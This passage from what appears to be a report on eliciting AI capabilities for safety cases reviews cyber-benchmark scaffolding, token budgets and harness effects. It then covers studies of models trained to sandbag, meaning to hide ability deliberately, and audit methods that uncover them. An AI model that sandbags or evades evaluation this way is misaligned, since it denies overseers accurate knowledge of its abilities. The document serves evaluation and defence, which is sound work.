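A plain question-and-answer test leaves out steps 3 and 4. That hardly matters for facts the model has memorised. But much of security work and scientific research consists of making a guess, testing it and correcting it, so even an expert would do badly if they had to write out the final answer without running anything.

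### What single-answer tests missed

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, and concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. In the tests on memory errors, the model received a program's source code and had to reply with a single input that would make the program misbehave, in a format that left no room for reasoning.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, considered Meta's test setup unrealistically difficult and ran the same tests with a scaffold they called Naptime. It gave the model a tool for reading code, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a way to submit answers to an automatic checker. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. The top score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00 with Naptime.

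That figure compares Meta's published score with the best of up to 20 attempts using Naptime. Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
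| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

With 20 attempts per prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's gain is fivefold. This understates the difference, because every success with the original prompt was only partial. An answer of about the right length earned half marks, and the GPT models reached that length by chance because their answers varied so much.

The two weaker models gained much less, in one case partly because both prompts omitted a basic detail, that the model had to exploit a flaw in the program. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72, so good tools alone had not been enough to reveal what it could do.

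On a second group of tests, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but only part of the gain came from the scaffold. The researchers had also added a more reliable crash detector, and some of the puzzles had an unintended easy solution. After they removed that solution, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with the original prompt and 0.55 with Naptime, both with the crash detector and 20 attempts. With a single attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower with Naptime (0.22) than without it (0.27). A complex scaffold gives a model more opportunities to make mistakes, so testers should also try a simple one and report the higher score.

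### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to say whether a jump from 0.20 to 1.00 on one benchmark is a bigger improvement than ten percentage points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such gains. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing $C$, and that adding a tool or scaffold raises its score from $p$ to $p^*$. Let $C'$ be the computing needed to train a model that scores $p^*$ without the addition. Then

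$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

For example, a model trained with $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations might score 40% on a test without web search and 55% with it. If a model without web search would need $5\times 10^{24}$ training operations to score 55%, search has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a smaller model with an enhancement had beaten a larger one without it. The ratio of the computing used to train the two models usually gives a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights and access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 20-fold. On another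 set of questions, Toolformer beat only a model that had taken 7 times as much computing to train as it had. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computing as its original training.

Most of the surveyed enhancements had a gain above 5, meaning that they improved performance by more than training with five times as much computing would. An agent scaffold had a gain above 10 on a programming benchmark, though it made the model about 80 times as expensive to run. The researchers estimated that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million. Few organisations could therefore have afforded to train a model with five times as much computing, but far more people can write or download a scaffold.

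Gains measured in this unit are limited evidence for a safety case. Each gain applies only to the benchmark it was measured on, whereas more training tends to improve a model at most things. Davidson and colleagues don't have high confidence in any single estimate, and their figures come from models that are now at least three years old. A developer therefore can't use a gain of 5 or 20 from this work to correct a current model's score on a cyber test.

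### What a small budget buys an attacker

Wei and colleagues asked how far an attacker could improve an agent with 8 hours on one H100 chip, which they priced at under $36. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, and ruled out help from people or stronger models. The attacker could:

- give the agent more attempts
- allow more rounds in each attempt
- have the model rewrite the task prompt after each failure, using the record of what went wrong
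- fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts
- have the model redesign the scaffold

The test set was 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The basic agent solved 58% of them in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds. Rewriting the prompt was the best method within the budget, raising the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. It did better than simply trying again and required only one extra step per attempt.

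The comparison is between one attempt at the start and several at the end, so it applies only where an attacker can retry from the same position. Someone who has copied a program to their own machine can do that, but someone attacking a live system often can't, because a few failed logins may lock the account. Wei and colleagues found smaller gains for attackers who can't retry, since they have to improve the agent before using it, and recommend separate risk assessments for the two situations.

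Adding rounds helped less and less, as the agent often got stuck repeating the same command. The minimum advice to evaluators is to keep raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and to publish the evidence that it has stopped.

An attacker has to budget for designing the agent as well as for computing. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) tested how much outsiders' ideas could add. Their organisation, Palisade Research, opened two hacking competitions to AI agents and offered $7,500 in prizes. It chose the 20 puzzles for the first event so that its own agent would solve about half.

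That agent solved 14 puzzles, while four of the seven agents that entered solved 19. One of those four took its team about 500 hours to develop. Another took 17 hours, which its team spent adapting existing agents and adjusting their prompts. A third was Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, which Palisade used off the shelf with a prompt for this kind of puzzle. Development time was therefore a poor guide to how much an attacker could get from a model, although the teams may not all have used the same model.

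The second event took place a week later and had 62 puzzles. The agent built with 500 hours of work solved 20, while Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 5. About two-thirds of the puzzles required connecting to outside machines, which Palisade had not built its harness to do. Anyone who saw only Palisade's score could easily have blamed the model instead of the harness.

Crowdsourcing has practical limits too. None of the nine security start-ups that Palisade invited took part. A developer would hesitate to give the public an unreleased model or to hold an open biology contest, so it would probably have to rely on a few vetted teams.

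### How the length of a run changes the score

Every test limits how long the agent may work, usually in tokens. A low limit used to matter little because older models soon got lost and wasted the extra tokens. In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company, reported that this had changed for cyber tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models released since November 2025 can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks had no successful attempt until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

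AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 times the budget, or about 4.6 doublings at 5.4 points each. If the trend continued, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. The early gains are cheap, though, since a run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

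A larger token budget matters most for long tasks. AISI and METR have timed people on their test tasks, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares those times with the fewest tokens any agent needed. Tasks that take people longer need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

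The token limit also affects a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best recent models, AISI's estimate at 80% reliability rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI acknowledges that the lower limit understates what the models can do, but still uses it to track progress because without it they succeed so often that their horizons can't be calculated. The 2-hour figure is therefore useful for comparing models but shouldn't be used in an inability argument.

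More tokens don't help equally everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using the same simple scaffold throughout. The table shows the average gain when they went beyond the budgets that published evaluations normally use. The last column converts each gain to a rate per tenfold increase:

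| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
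| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose only slightly, but the budget also grew by only about a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, they were rising nearly as fast as FrontierMath scores, and McFadyen and colleagues found that all six models were still improving at the limit. A slight gain from a slightly larger budget therefore doesn't show that a score has levelled off.

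A score can mislead even after it has truly levelled off. On The Last Ones, the curve flattened for the oldest of five models because it could do little of the task, and for the newest because it could already do most of it. McFadyen and colleagues caution that weak gains reflect their set-up, and that other tools or scaffolds might produce larger ones.

The researchers also let the model resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam, which added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points without it. A safety case should use the condition that matches the attacker's, which will usually be with feedback for hackers and without it for a novice in a laboratory.

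AISI suggests that evaluators use *cost per success*, a measure Irregular proposed, to choose a budget. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 short runs cost $100 and 2 succeed, 100 medium runs cost $400 and 20 succeed, and 100 long runs cost $1,000 and 25 succeed. The costs per success are $50, $20 and $40. AISI recommends finding the budget with the lowest cost per success, here the medium one, to avoid paying for tokens that achieve little.

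That budget is probably what an attacker with many interchangeable targets would spend. The model can do more with a larger one, since the long runs produced five more successes. An attacker who wants to break into one valuable system could easily afford those runs, so an inability argument should use the highest budget that such an attacker might pay for.

### One model, two harnesses

The clearest recent example of a score depending on the harness comes from ARC-AGI-3, which does not test dangerous capabilities. It is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

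ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The "Standard" harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses features designed by OpenAI, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compact long conversations. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but that explains very little of the gap:

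| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Astra scored higher with OpenAI's features and no extra reasoning than it ever did on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The Standard runs also cost more, and could cost more than twice as much for a far lower score, so greater spending does not explain the higher score.

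OpenAI had the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's low scores surprised OpenAI, and that they tripled when OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and turned on compaction.

Using different harnesses can also distort comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that press coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both harnesses. It considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies, but a developer making an inability argument needs the higher score, since attackers have no reason to give up features that help them.

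### METR's rules for sorting failures and stopping

A tester who sees an agent fail has to decide whether to improve the scaffold or accept the result. METR (2024) published guidelines for this decision, mainly for tests of whether a model can act autonomously. Under the guidelines, evaluators improve the agent on a development set of tasks, and only then run it on a separate test set, with a token budget for each task. If they tuned the agent on the test tasks, a high score might reflect hints about those tasks, and nobody could tell how the agent would do on others.

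METR expects at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold available. The evaluators then read the records of failed runs and sort the failures:

| Kind of failure | Examples | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses; it wrongly claims that it can't use the internet | Fix the problem and rerun, repair it and continue, or count the run as a success |
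| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or loses track of earlier information | Let the failure stand, after trying to fix it on the development set |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix the main cases on the development set and let the rest stand |

A spurious failure is one that an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct. The model also tends to repeat the error in the same direction, for example by always assuming that a task is easier than it is. The formatting errors that held gpt-oss back in OpenAI's cyber tests would count as spurious. Counting a run with a spurious failure as a success may overstate the model's ability, but when arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability, it is safer to overstate its ability than to understate it.

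Evaluators may stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and have either addressed all the major kinds of failure or addressed the five most important while new kinds keep appearing. This gives them the stopping rule that Shah and colleagues lacked. The second option is lenient, because if new kinds of failure appear each time evaluators fix the old ones, the agent may still be improving, and a more patient attacker could continue.

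The word "real" can also mislead, because METR's definition covers both failures where the model lacks the ability and failures where a suitable tool would take a lot of work to build. If Glazunov and Brand had not written a debugger for their agent, some of its failures might have looked "real".

METR also treats a low success rate on easy tasks as a sign that something is wrong with the elicitation. A much higher score on the development set suggests that the evaluators have fitted the agent too closely to those tasks, and they should then also test a less specialised version. Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and do not expect another team to do much better. METR suggests testing that declaration by having another team try, roughly as Palisade's competition did.

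METR called the guidelines "reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. It hoped a small, experienced team could complete the process within a month, and acknowledged that misclassified failures could skew the result in either direction.

The procedure is also much better suited to ordinary underelicitation than to sandbagging. A model that deliberately underperforms can do so at every step of a run, however good its tools are, and its mistakes may look like real failures. METR recommends trying the procedure on a password-locked model, which would at least show how much of a known hidden ability the procedure recovers.

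### Whether a better scaffold might always exist

A critic can respond to any null result by saying that another scaffold would have worked, and nobody can try them all. This objection has been right before. Glazunov and Brand overturned Meta's conclusion within months. Petrov and Volkov cite a similar case in which GPT-4o's success rate on another set of security puzzles rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work on the agent.

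The best reply is to tie the claim to a particular attacker, as the 2024 cyber template does, so that it covers only the scaffolds that this attacker could build or obtain. Let $S(A,B,t)$ be the set of scaffolds available to attacker $A$ with budget $B$ up to date $t$, let $c(s)$ be the model's score with scaffold $s$, and let $\tau$ be the danger threshold. The claim is then

$$\max_{s\,\in\,S(A,B,t)} c(s) < \tau.$$

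A critic now has to describe a scaffold that this attacker could have had in time, and the developer can go and test it.

Stating the budget in money also shows whether a test gave the model as many runs and tokens as an attacker could afford. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, the $1,000 available to the template's data analyst pays for around 100 runs with a limit of 50 million tokens each. An evaluation that gives a model ten attempts with 2.5 million tokens each provides less than even this attacker could buy. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical sophistication from the person running the agent.

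Some developers accept that their elicitation effort should scale with the resources of the relevant attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, quotes one policy that commits the company to this. The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this point and asked for more detail about the attackers' resources. Without that detail, an outsider can't check whether the testers matched them.

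The reply is weaker against a well-funded state, because no evaluation team will spend a billion dollars building scaffolds. The developer then has to show that large increases in budget and several independent scaffolds no longer improve performance, and leave a safety margin for what the tests missed. This is currently difficult for cyber tasks, because all ten models that AISI tested on its capture-the-flag puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens.

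The date of an evaluation matters as much as its budget, because tokens get cheaper and the same $1,000 buys longer runs each year. A scaffold that took one team 500 hours to build may later be a free download. New models change results even faster. Among models released up to February 2026, the best run on The Last Ones completed 22 of its 32 steps. According to McFadyen and colleagues, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released that April, was the first to finish it.

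A developer should therefore give each inability claim an expiry date, and repeat the tests sooner if a much better scaffold appears or prices fall sharply. METR suggests that evaluators also predict how much a model will improve with further elicitation, and later check the prediction. After a few rounds, the developer would have a record of how far its first scores tend to fall below what further elicitation achieves, and could base its safety margin on that.

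## Prompting methods and one-example training compared on models that hide ability

An outside evaluator often can't train a model or see its weights and can only send it text, so prompting is the main way to look for an ability that the model doesn't show. Prompting takes few resources, but a failed prompt is weak evidence of what the model can do. Researchers have therefore tested prompting on models they built to hide an ability, and compared it with fine-tuning on a few correct examples, or even one.

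### What an evaluator can try without training

In *few-shot prompting*, the evaluator puts several correctly answered questions before the test question. The model tends to continue the pattern of good answers. SFT uses the same kind of examples, but few-shot prompting doesn't change the weights, so its effect is limited to that prompt.

In *prefilling*, the evaluator writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "The correct answer is", and the model continues from there. According to Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, the idea is that a partly written answer can override an instruction to underperform. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares ways of auditing models with hidden behaviours, includes prefilling among its auditors' tools.

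*Spilling the Beans* (2025) cites researchers who used prefilling to make DeepSeek-R1 discuss political topics it had been trained to avoid. But an outside evaluator can prefill only if the developer's interface allows it. When that paper appeared, Anthropic's interface allowed it but OpenAI's did not, so testers of OpenAI's models could only make up the model's earlier turns in the conversation, which is a weaker method.

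A *persona* prompt tells the model to answer as someone else, such as an experienced security researcher. Some auditors instead have the model write the user's next message, in case it reveals information there that it withholds when answering as itself. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested this on models with secrets. The results depended heavily on wording, as they did with prefilling, so an evaluator who tries two or three wordings and finds nothing has learned very little.

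A developer can also give the evaluator a helpful-only version of the model. This made a great difference with gpt-oss, but refusals are easy to see. Removing refusals is less obviously useful with a model that answers every question and gets many wrong.

### Multiple-choice questions and code

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and *activation steering*, which adds a fixed quantity to a model's intermediate computations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. It tested these methods on password-locked models and on a harder type, called circuit-broken. Niyigaba and colleagues describe a circuit-broken model as a password-locked model given extra training so that its internal computations, as well as its words, differ when the password is missing.

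According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, while steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked on code-writing tasks, so they recommended it.

The difference between the two kinds of task probably comes from answer length. On a multiple-choice question, a prompt only has to change one letter. A program may run to hundreds of tokens, and the model can revert to poor performance at any of them. An experiment in *Reference-Grafting* supports this explanation. On one of Hofstätter's circuit-broken models, an edit to the activations seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance when the researchers looked only at the choice of answer, but the figure fell to 35% when they also required coherent text. Many dangerous tasks,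 such as writing an attack program or a laboratory protocol, are more like coding than like a multiple-choice test, so success with prompts on multiple-choice questions is poor evidence that they would work on those tasks.

Later work has weakened two of the conclusions. *Reference-Grafting* used a different kind of steering on Hofstätter's password-locked models and recovered 94% and 99% of the hidden multiple-choice performance in two of them, and 44% in a third. Steering can therefore work, depending on the kind of edit. In a circuit-broken model built for the same paper, fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the hidden ability. Fine-tuning is still the most reliable of the three methods, but it isn't certain to succeed.

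### When prompting beats fine-tuning

Niyigaba and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same models. They first gave four ordinary open-weight models a prompt that encouraged wrong answers, then tried to get correct answers with that prompt still in place. The table gives the percentage correct on MMLU. The fine-tuning here is LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and its figures are averages over five runs.

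| Model | No elicitation | Prefilling | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning on four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 30.8 | 15.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.3 | 42.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 27.8 | 20.0 | 74.5 |

Prompting worked very well on Qwen, where it beat fine-tuning, but it worked poorly on the other three models and sometimes lowered scores. Five correct examples lowered Mistral's score by almost 9 points, and on a test of grade-school science they lowered it from 16.5% to 6.4%. Guessing at random among four options would give about 25%. A model that scores far below that while giving usable answers must know many of the right answers in order to avoid them, so a very low score on a multiple-choice test can itself be a warning sign of hidden ability.

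They then tested the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, again on multiple-choice questions:

| Test model | Prefilling | Five examples in the prompt | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked Mistral (base) | 57.0 | 57.8 | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| Password-locked Mistral (instruct) | 50.3 | 51.4 | 21.5 | 17.8 |
| Circuit-broken Mistral (base) | 60.8 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
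| Circuit-broken Mistral (instruct) | 25.4 | 28.1 | 34.0 | 29.4 |

Prompting worked much better than fine-tuning on the password-locked models. With the instruct model (one trained to follow instructions, unlike a base model), fine-tuning alone produced a score no better than guessing, while five examples in the prompt raised it above 50%. An evaluator who had used only fine-tuning might have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

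Two differences probably explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that one or a few demonstrations unlock a password-locked model. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues used 4 to 16 in the experiments where they report a number. Niyigaba and colleagues also took all their demonstrations from MMLU, but Hofstätter's models came with WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, so the fine-tuning may not have used examples of the tested task.

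Results from fine-tuning on very few examples also vary a lot between runs. With four examples, full fine-tuning brought Qwen to an average of 63.6% on MMLU, with a standard deviation of 19 points over five runs. With sixteen, the average was 73.8% and the standard deviation 2 points. Anyone who sees no improvement after fine-tuning once on a handful of examples should try other examples before drawing a conclusion.

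Niyigaba and colleagues also combined each prompting method with switching off selected parts of the model. In Llama, this raised the five-example MMLU score from 20% to 47%. On the Hofstätter models, it never added more than 1.4 points. Combining methods takes little effort and can help a great deal, but the gain on one model is a poor predictor of the gain on another.

### Five models and two rounds of judgement

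In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding ability. Taylor and colleagues at AISI, the research non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a more realistic exercise in which the evaluators did not know.

One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on at least one test. The other three were honest. A second team, the evaluators, had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning puzzles, code completion, capture-the-flag exercises, graduate-level science questions and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. An underperforming model had to be able to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test than it normally did. The evaluators also had a small model they knew was honest, for comparison.

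In a 40-person-hour practice round with simpler models, the evaluators caught one of two underperforming models and raised no false alarms. The final round had two phases. In the first, they had 160 person-hours and could do almost anything except train the models. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours with the same models and could also train them. After each phase, they estimated the probability that each model was underperforming. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for an underperforming model or at most 50% for an honest one.

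| Model | Truth | Probability after phase one | Probability after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Cedar | Underperforms on several tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (correct) |
| Maple | Honest | 91% (wrong) | 49% (correct) |
| Oak | Underperforms on capture-the-flag only | 93% (correct) | 49% (wrong) |
| Yew | Honest | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The evaluators judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They would have got three right by calling all five honest. After the first phase they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy, although it was one of the two that underperformed. The exact probabilities deserve little weight, because the evaluators probably exaggerated them to satisfy the rules. Maple and Oak both finished at 49%, just under the threshold, and one of those judgements was correct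 and the other wrong.

### Why the prompts misled the evaluators

The evaluators based most of their first-phase judgements on prompting. They tried few-shot examples and sixteen system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and looked for unusually large improvements. They included some prompts with no obvious reason to help an honest model, such as Bible verses, hoping that only an underperforming model would improve with them.

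Honest models often improved as much as models that hide ability, even with the irrelevant prompts. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew. Each honest model also responded to different prompts, so the trusted comparison model's improvement could not be used to judge how much was normal. There were too many combinations of prompt, model and test to repeat each one often enough to distinguish a real gain from noise.

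Prompting produced one correct result, when an 8-point rise in Oak's capture-the-flag score made the evaluators suspect that the model was hiding ability. But they had seen similar gains in honest models, so they had no principled way to know that this one was different.

The evaluators also questioned the models directly, tried to jailbreak them, and had them write the user's side of a conversation. The underperforming models produced incriminating output no more often than the honest ones. Readings of the models' internal activations pointed to Cedar, but the evaluators didn't trust those readings enough to act on them.

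The evaluators took Yew's ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones, partly because they expected a model of its size to do better. Yew was a copy of the trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. A developer could easily make the same error with a new model that falls short of its predicted scores.

### What one correct demonstration did

In the second phase, the evaluators could use up to sixteen demonstrations for each test, all from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. They chose to train on just one at a time, because they expected a single example to improve honest models less. For each model and test, they

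1. picked a problem that the model struggled with and a record of Claude solving it
2. fine-tuned the model on that record many times over, testing it as they went
3. kept the version with the highest score.

Training on one demonstration restored Cedar's full performance on every test where it had been holding back, and the gains roughly matched how much ability it had hidden. The evaluators ran out of time before they could train any model on capture-the-flag, so they didn't discover that Oak was hiding ability there. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one demonstration after the exercise, its score rose by about 35 points, compared with 8 points from prompting.

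Training on one test raised scores on other tests for Cedar but not for Oak. Training on a single science demonstration raised Cedar's score by 17 points on capture-the-flag and 41 points on tic-tac-toe, because Cedar was also underperforming on science and correcting that carried over to the other tests. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag. Training it on a demonstration from the reasoning puzzles raised its puzzle score by 7 points but did not improve its capture-the-flag score. If training on other tasks fails to raise a model's score, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

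Anti-refusal training didn't recover the hidden ability of either model. Training them to comply with harmful requests reduced refusals almost to zero, but test scores didn't improve and mostly got worse. Changing the training settings afterwards made no difference. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had recovered hidden ability this way, but Taylor and colleagues point out that those studies often used training examples much closer to the tests. Practice on the task, rather than the removal of refusals, may have raised the scores. Testing a helpful-only model therefore rules out refusal as the cause of a low score, but the model could still be hiding ability without refusing.

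The exercise has several limits. Both underperforming models came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B, and other base models may respond differently to training. All the tests had clear right answers. The exercise included only ten models, counting the practice round, and one team of evaluators, too few to estimate how often any method succeeds.

The biggest doubt, as with the earlier password-locked models, is whether underperformance that researchers train into a model resembles underperformance that might arise on its own. These models never had to reason about whether to hold back. A model that had to decide this in its written reasoning might be easier to catch, but might also resist the training that worked here.

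### Removing underperformance without detecting it

Training on one demonstration was the evaluators' best detector, but it still produced false alarms. Baobab, an honest model, improved by 10 points on the science questions, so the evaluators continued to believe it was underperforming there. The trusted comparison model also gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. An honest model can improve for ordinary reasons, such as learning the expected format or a better approach.

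Let $h$ be the ability that a model is hiding on a test, $e$ the ordinary improvement that it gets from training, and $g$ the gain that the evaluator sees. Then

$$g = h + e.$$

The evaluator observes only the gain, $g$. A gain of 10 points could come from a model that hid 10 points and learned nothing, or from an honest model that gained 10 points by learning. Since a model counted as underperforming in the exercise if it hid as little as 10 points, no cut-off could have separated these two models. Oak, for example, was hiding about 13 points but gained about 35, so roughly 22 points of its gain came from something other than the hidden ability.

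A developer can argue inability without separating $h$ from $e$. Suppose a model scores 40% on a dangerous task before training and 50% afterwards, and the danger threshold is 70%. The developer can compare the 50% with the threshold whether or not the model was hiding ability before training. If it wasn't, the trained score overstates its earlier ability, which makes the argument more cautious. In the terms of the 2024 cyber template, the developer may not have to show that the model wasn't sandbagging, provided the developer can show that the training would have removed any sandbagging.

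However, the overestimate can be too large to be useful. After training on one winning game of tic-tac-toe, most models scored close to 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves from the demonstration. A developer who got this result on a dangerous task might restrict a harmless model. Developers can avoid this by using test problems that a model can't solve by copying the example. Keeping the best of many test scores also inflates the result, because scores vary partly by chance. This matters little when the result is used as an upper estimate of ability, but it makes false alarms more likely when the result is used to detect hidden ability.

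Detecting sandbagging is still useful to developers, because deliberate underperformance would cast doubt on a model's other test results and its general trustworthiness. But *Propensities Please* (2026) observes that testers measure sandbagging against the model's actual ability, which they may not know.

That paper avoids the problem by using harmless questions. It first tests the model normally and keeps only the questions answered correctly. It then asks them again with a note presenting them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. Any drop in the score must come from the note or from chance, since the model has already answered these questions correctly. In this experiment, the model also gets a prompt that gives it a motive to underperform on such evaluations. The method can show that a model is willing to hold back, but it can't show how much ability the model hides on dangerous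 questions, because those look dangerous even without the note.

Taylor and colleagues accordingly recommend that, for now, developers concentrate on removing possible sandbagging by training on the tested task.

### One demonstration as a yardstick

A method that uses no demonstrations is most valuable where nobody can write one. Unfortunately, it is hardest to check there, since the evaluator has nothing to compare the result with. The sensible course is to try it first on a similar task for which a correct demonstration exists. If $s_0$ is the model's original score, $s_1$ its score after training on one demonstration and $s_m$ its score with the other method, the comparison is

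$$\frac{s_m - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}.$$

For prompting on Oak this comes to 8/35, or about 0.23. A method that recovers less than a quarter of what one example recovers can't by itself support a claim of inability. Evaluators should make the same comparison for RL, a new scaffold or an edit to the activations. If a method matches or beats the demonstration on several such tasks, they have some reason to trust it on tasks where no demonstration exists.

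One training example is too few for multiple-choice tests. The evaluator should repeat the training with different examples and count the best result, because results varied so much for Niyigaba and colleagues. The evaluator should also keep using prompting, which takes minutes and occasionally reveals an ability that a small fine-tuning run misses.

### When nobody has a correct example

Evaluators can find correct examples in public sources. A cyber team can use old software vulnerabilities whose exploits are public, and a biology team can use published laboratory protocols.

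For other tasks, there may be no example to train on. Nobody can write out an ideal year-long research project, and training on a record of a failed attempt would teach the model the wrong behavior. Taylor and colleagues add that even when demonstrations exist, training a reasoning model on another model's solutions may disrupt the way it has learned to work through problems and lower its performance.

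Testers who can judge answers but can't produce good ones can use RL. If the model rarely succeeds by itself, they can start the RL with a few mediocre demonstrations.

If testers can neither produce nor recognise a good answer, they have to train the model on tasks they can check and hope the effect carries over. It did with Cedar but not with Oak. Prompts and helpful-only versions are still worth trying because any success would be informative, but their failure would add little to the safety case. The developer would do better to limit the inability claim to tasks where it has correct examples or a reliable grader, and to rely on safeguards for the rest.

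## Changing weights and activations directly

Evaluators who can neither write a good answer nor recognise one can still alter the model's weights or activations and rerun the ordinary test. Some of these methods need no demonstrations. They also depend less on the model's cooperation, because they change how the model computes its answer. By contrast, a prompt works only if the model responds to it, and RL works only if some of the model's attempts are good.

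When such edits succeed, they can also give clearer evidence that the model already had the ability. A model trained on examples may score higher because it learned something from them. Random noise contains no information about chemistry or arithmetic, so if noise raises a score well above guessing, the ability must already have been in the weights.

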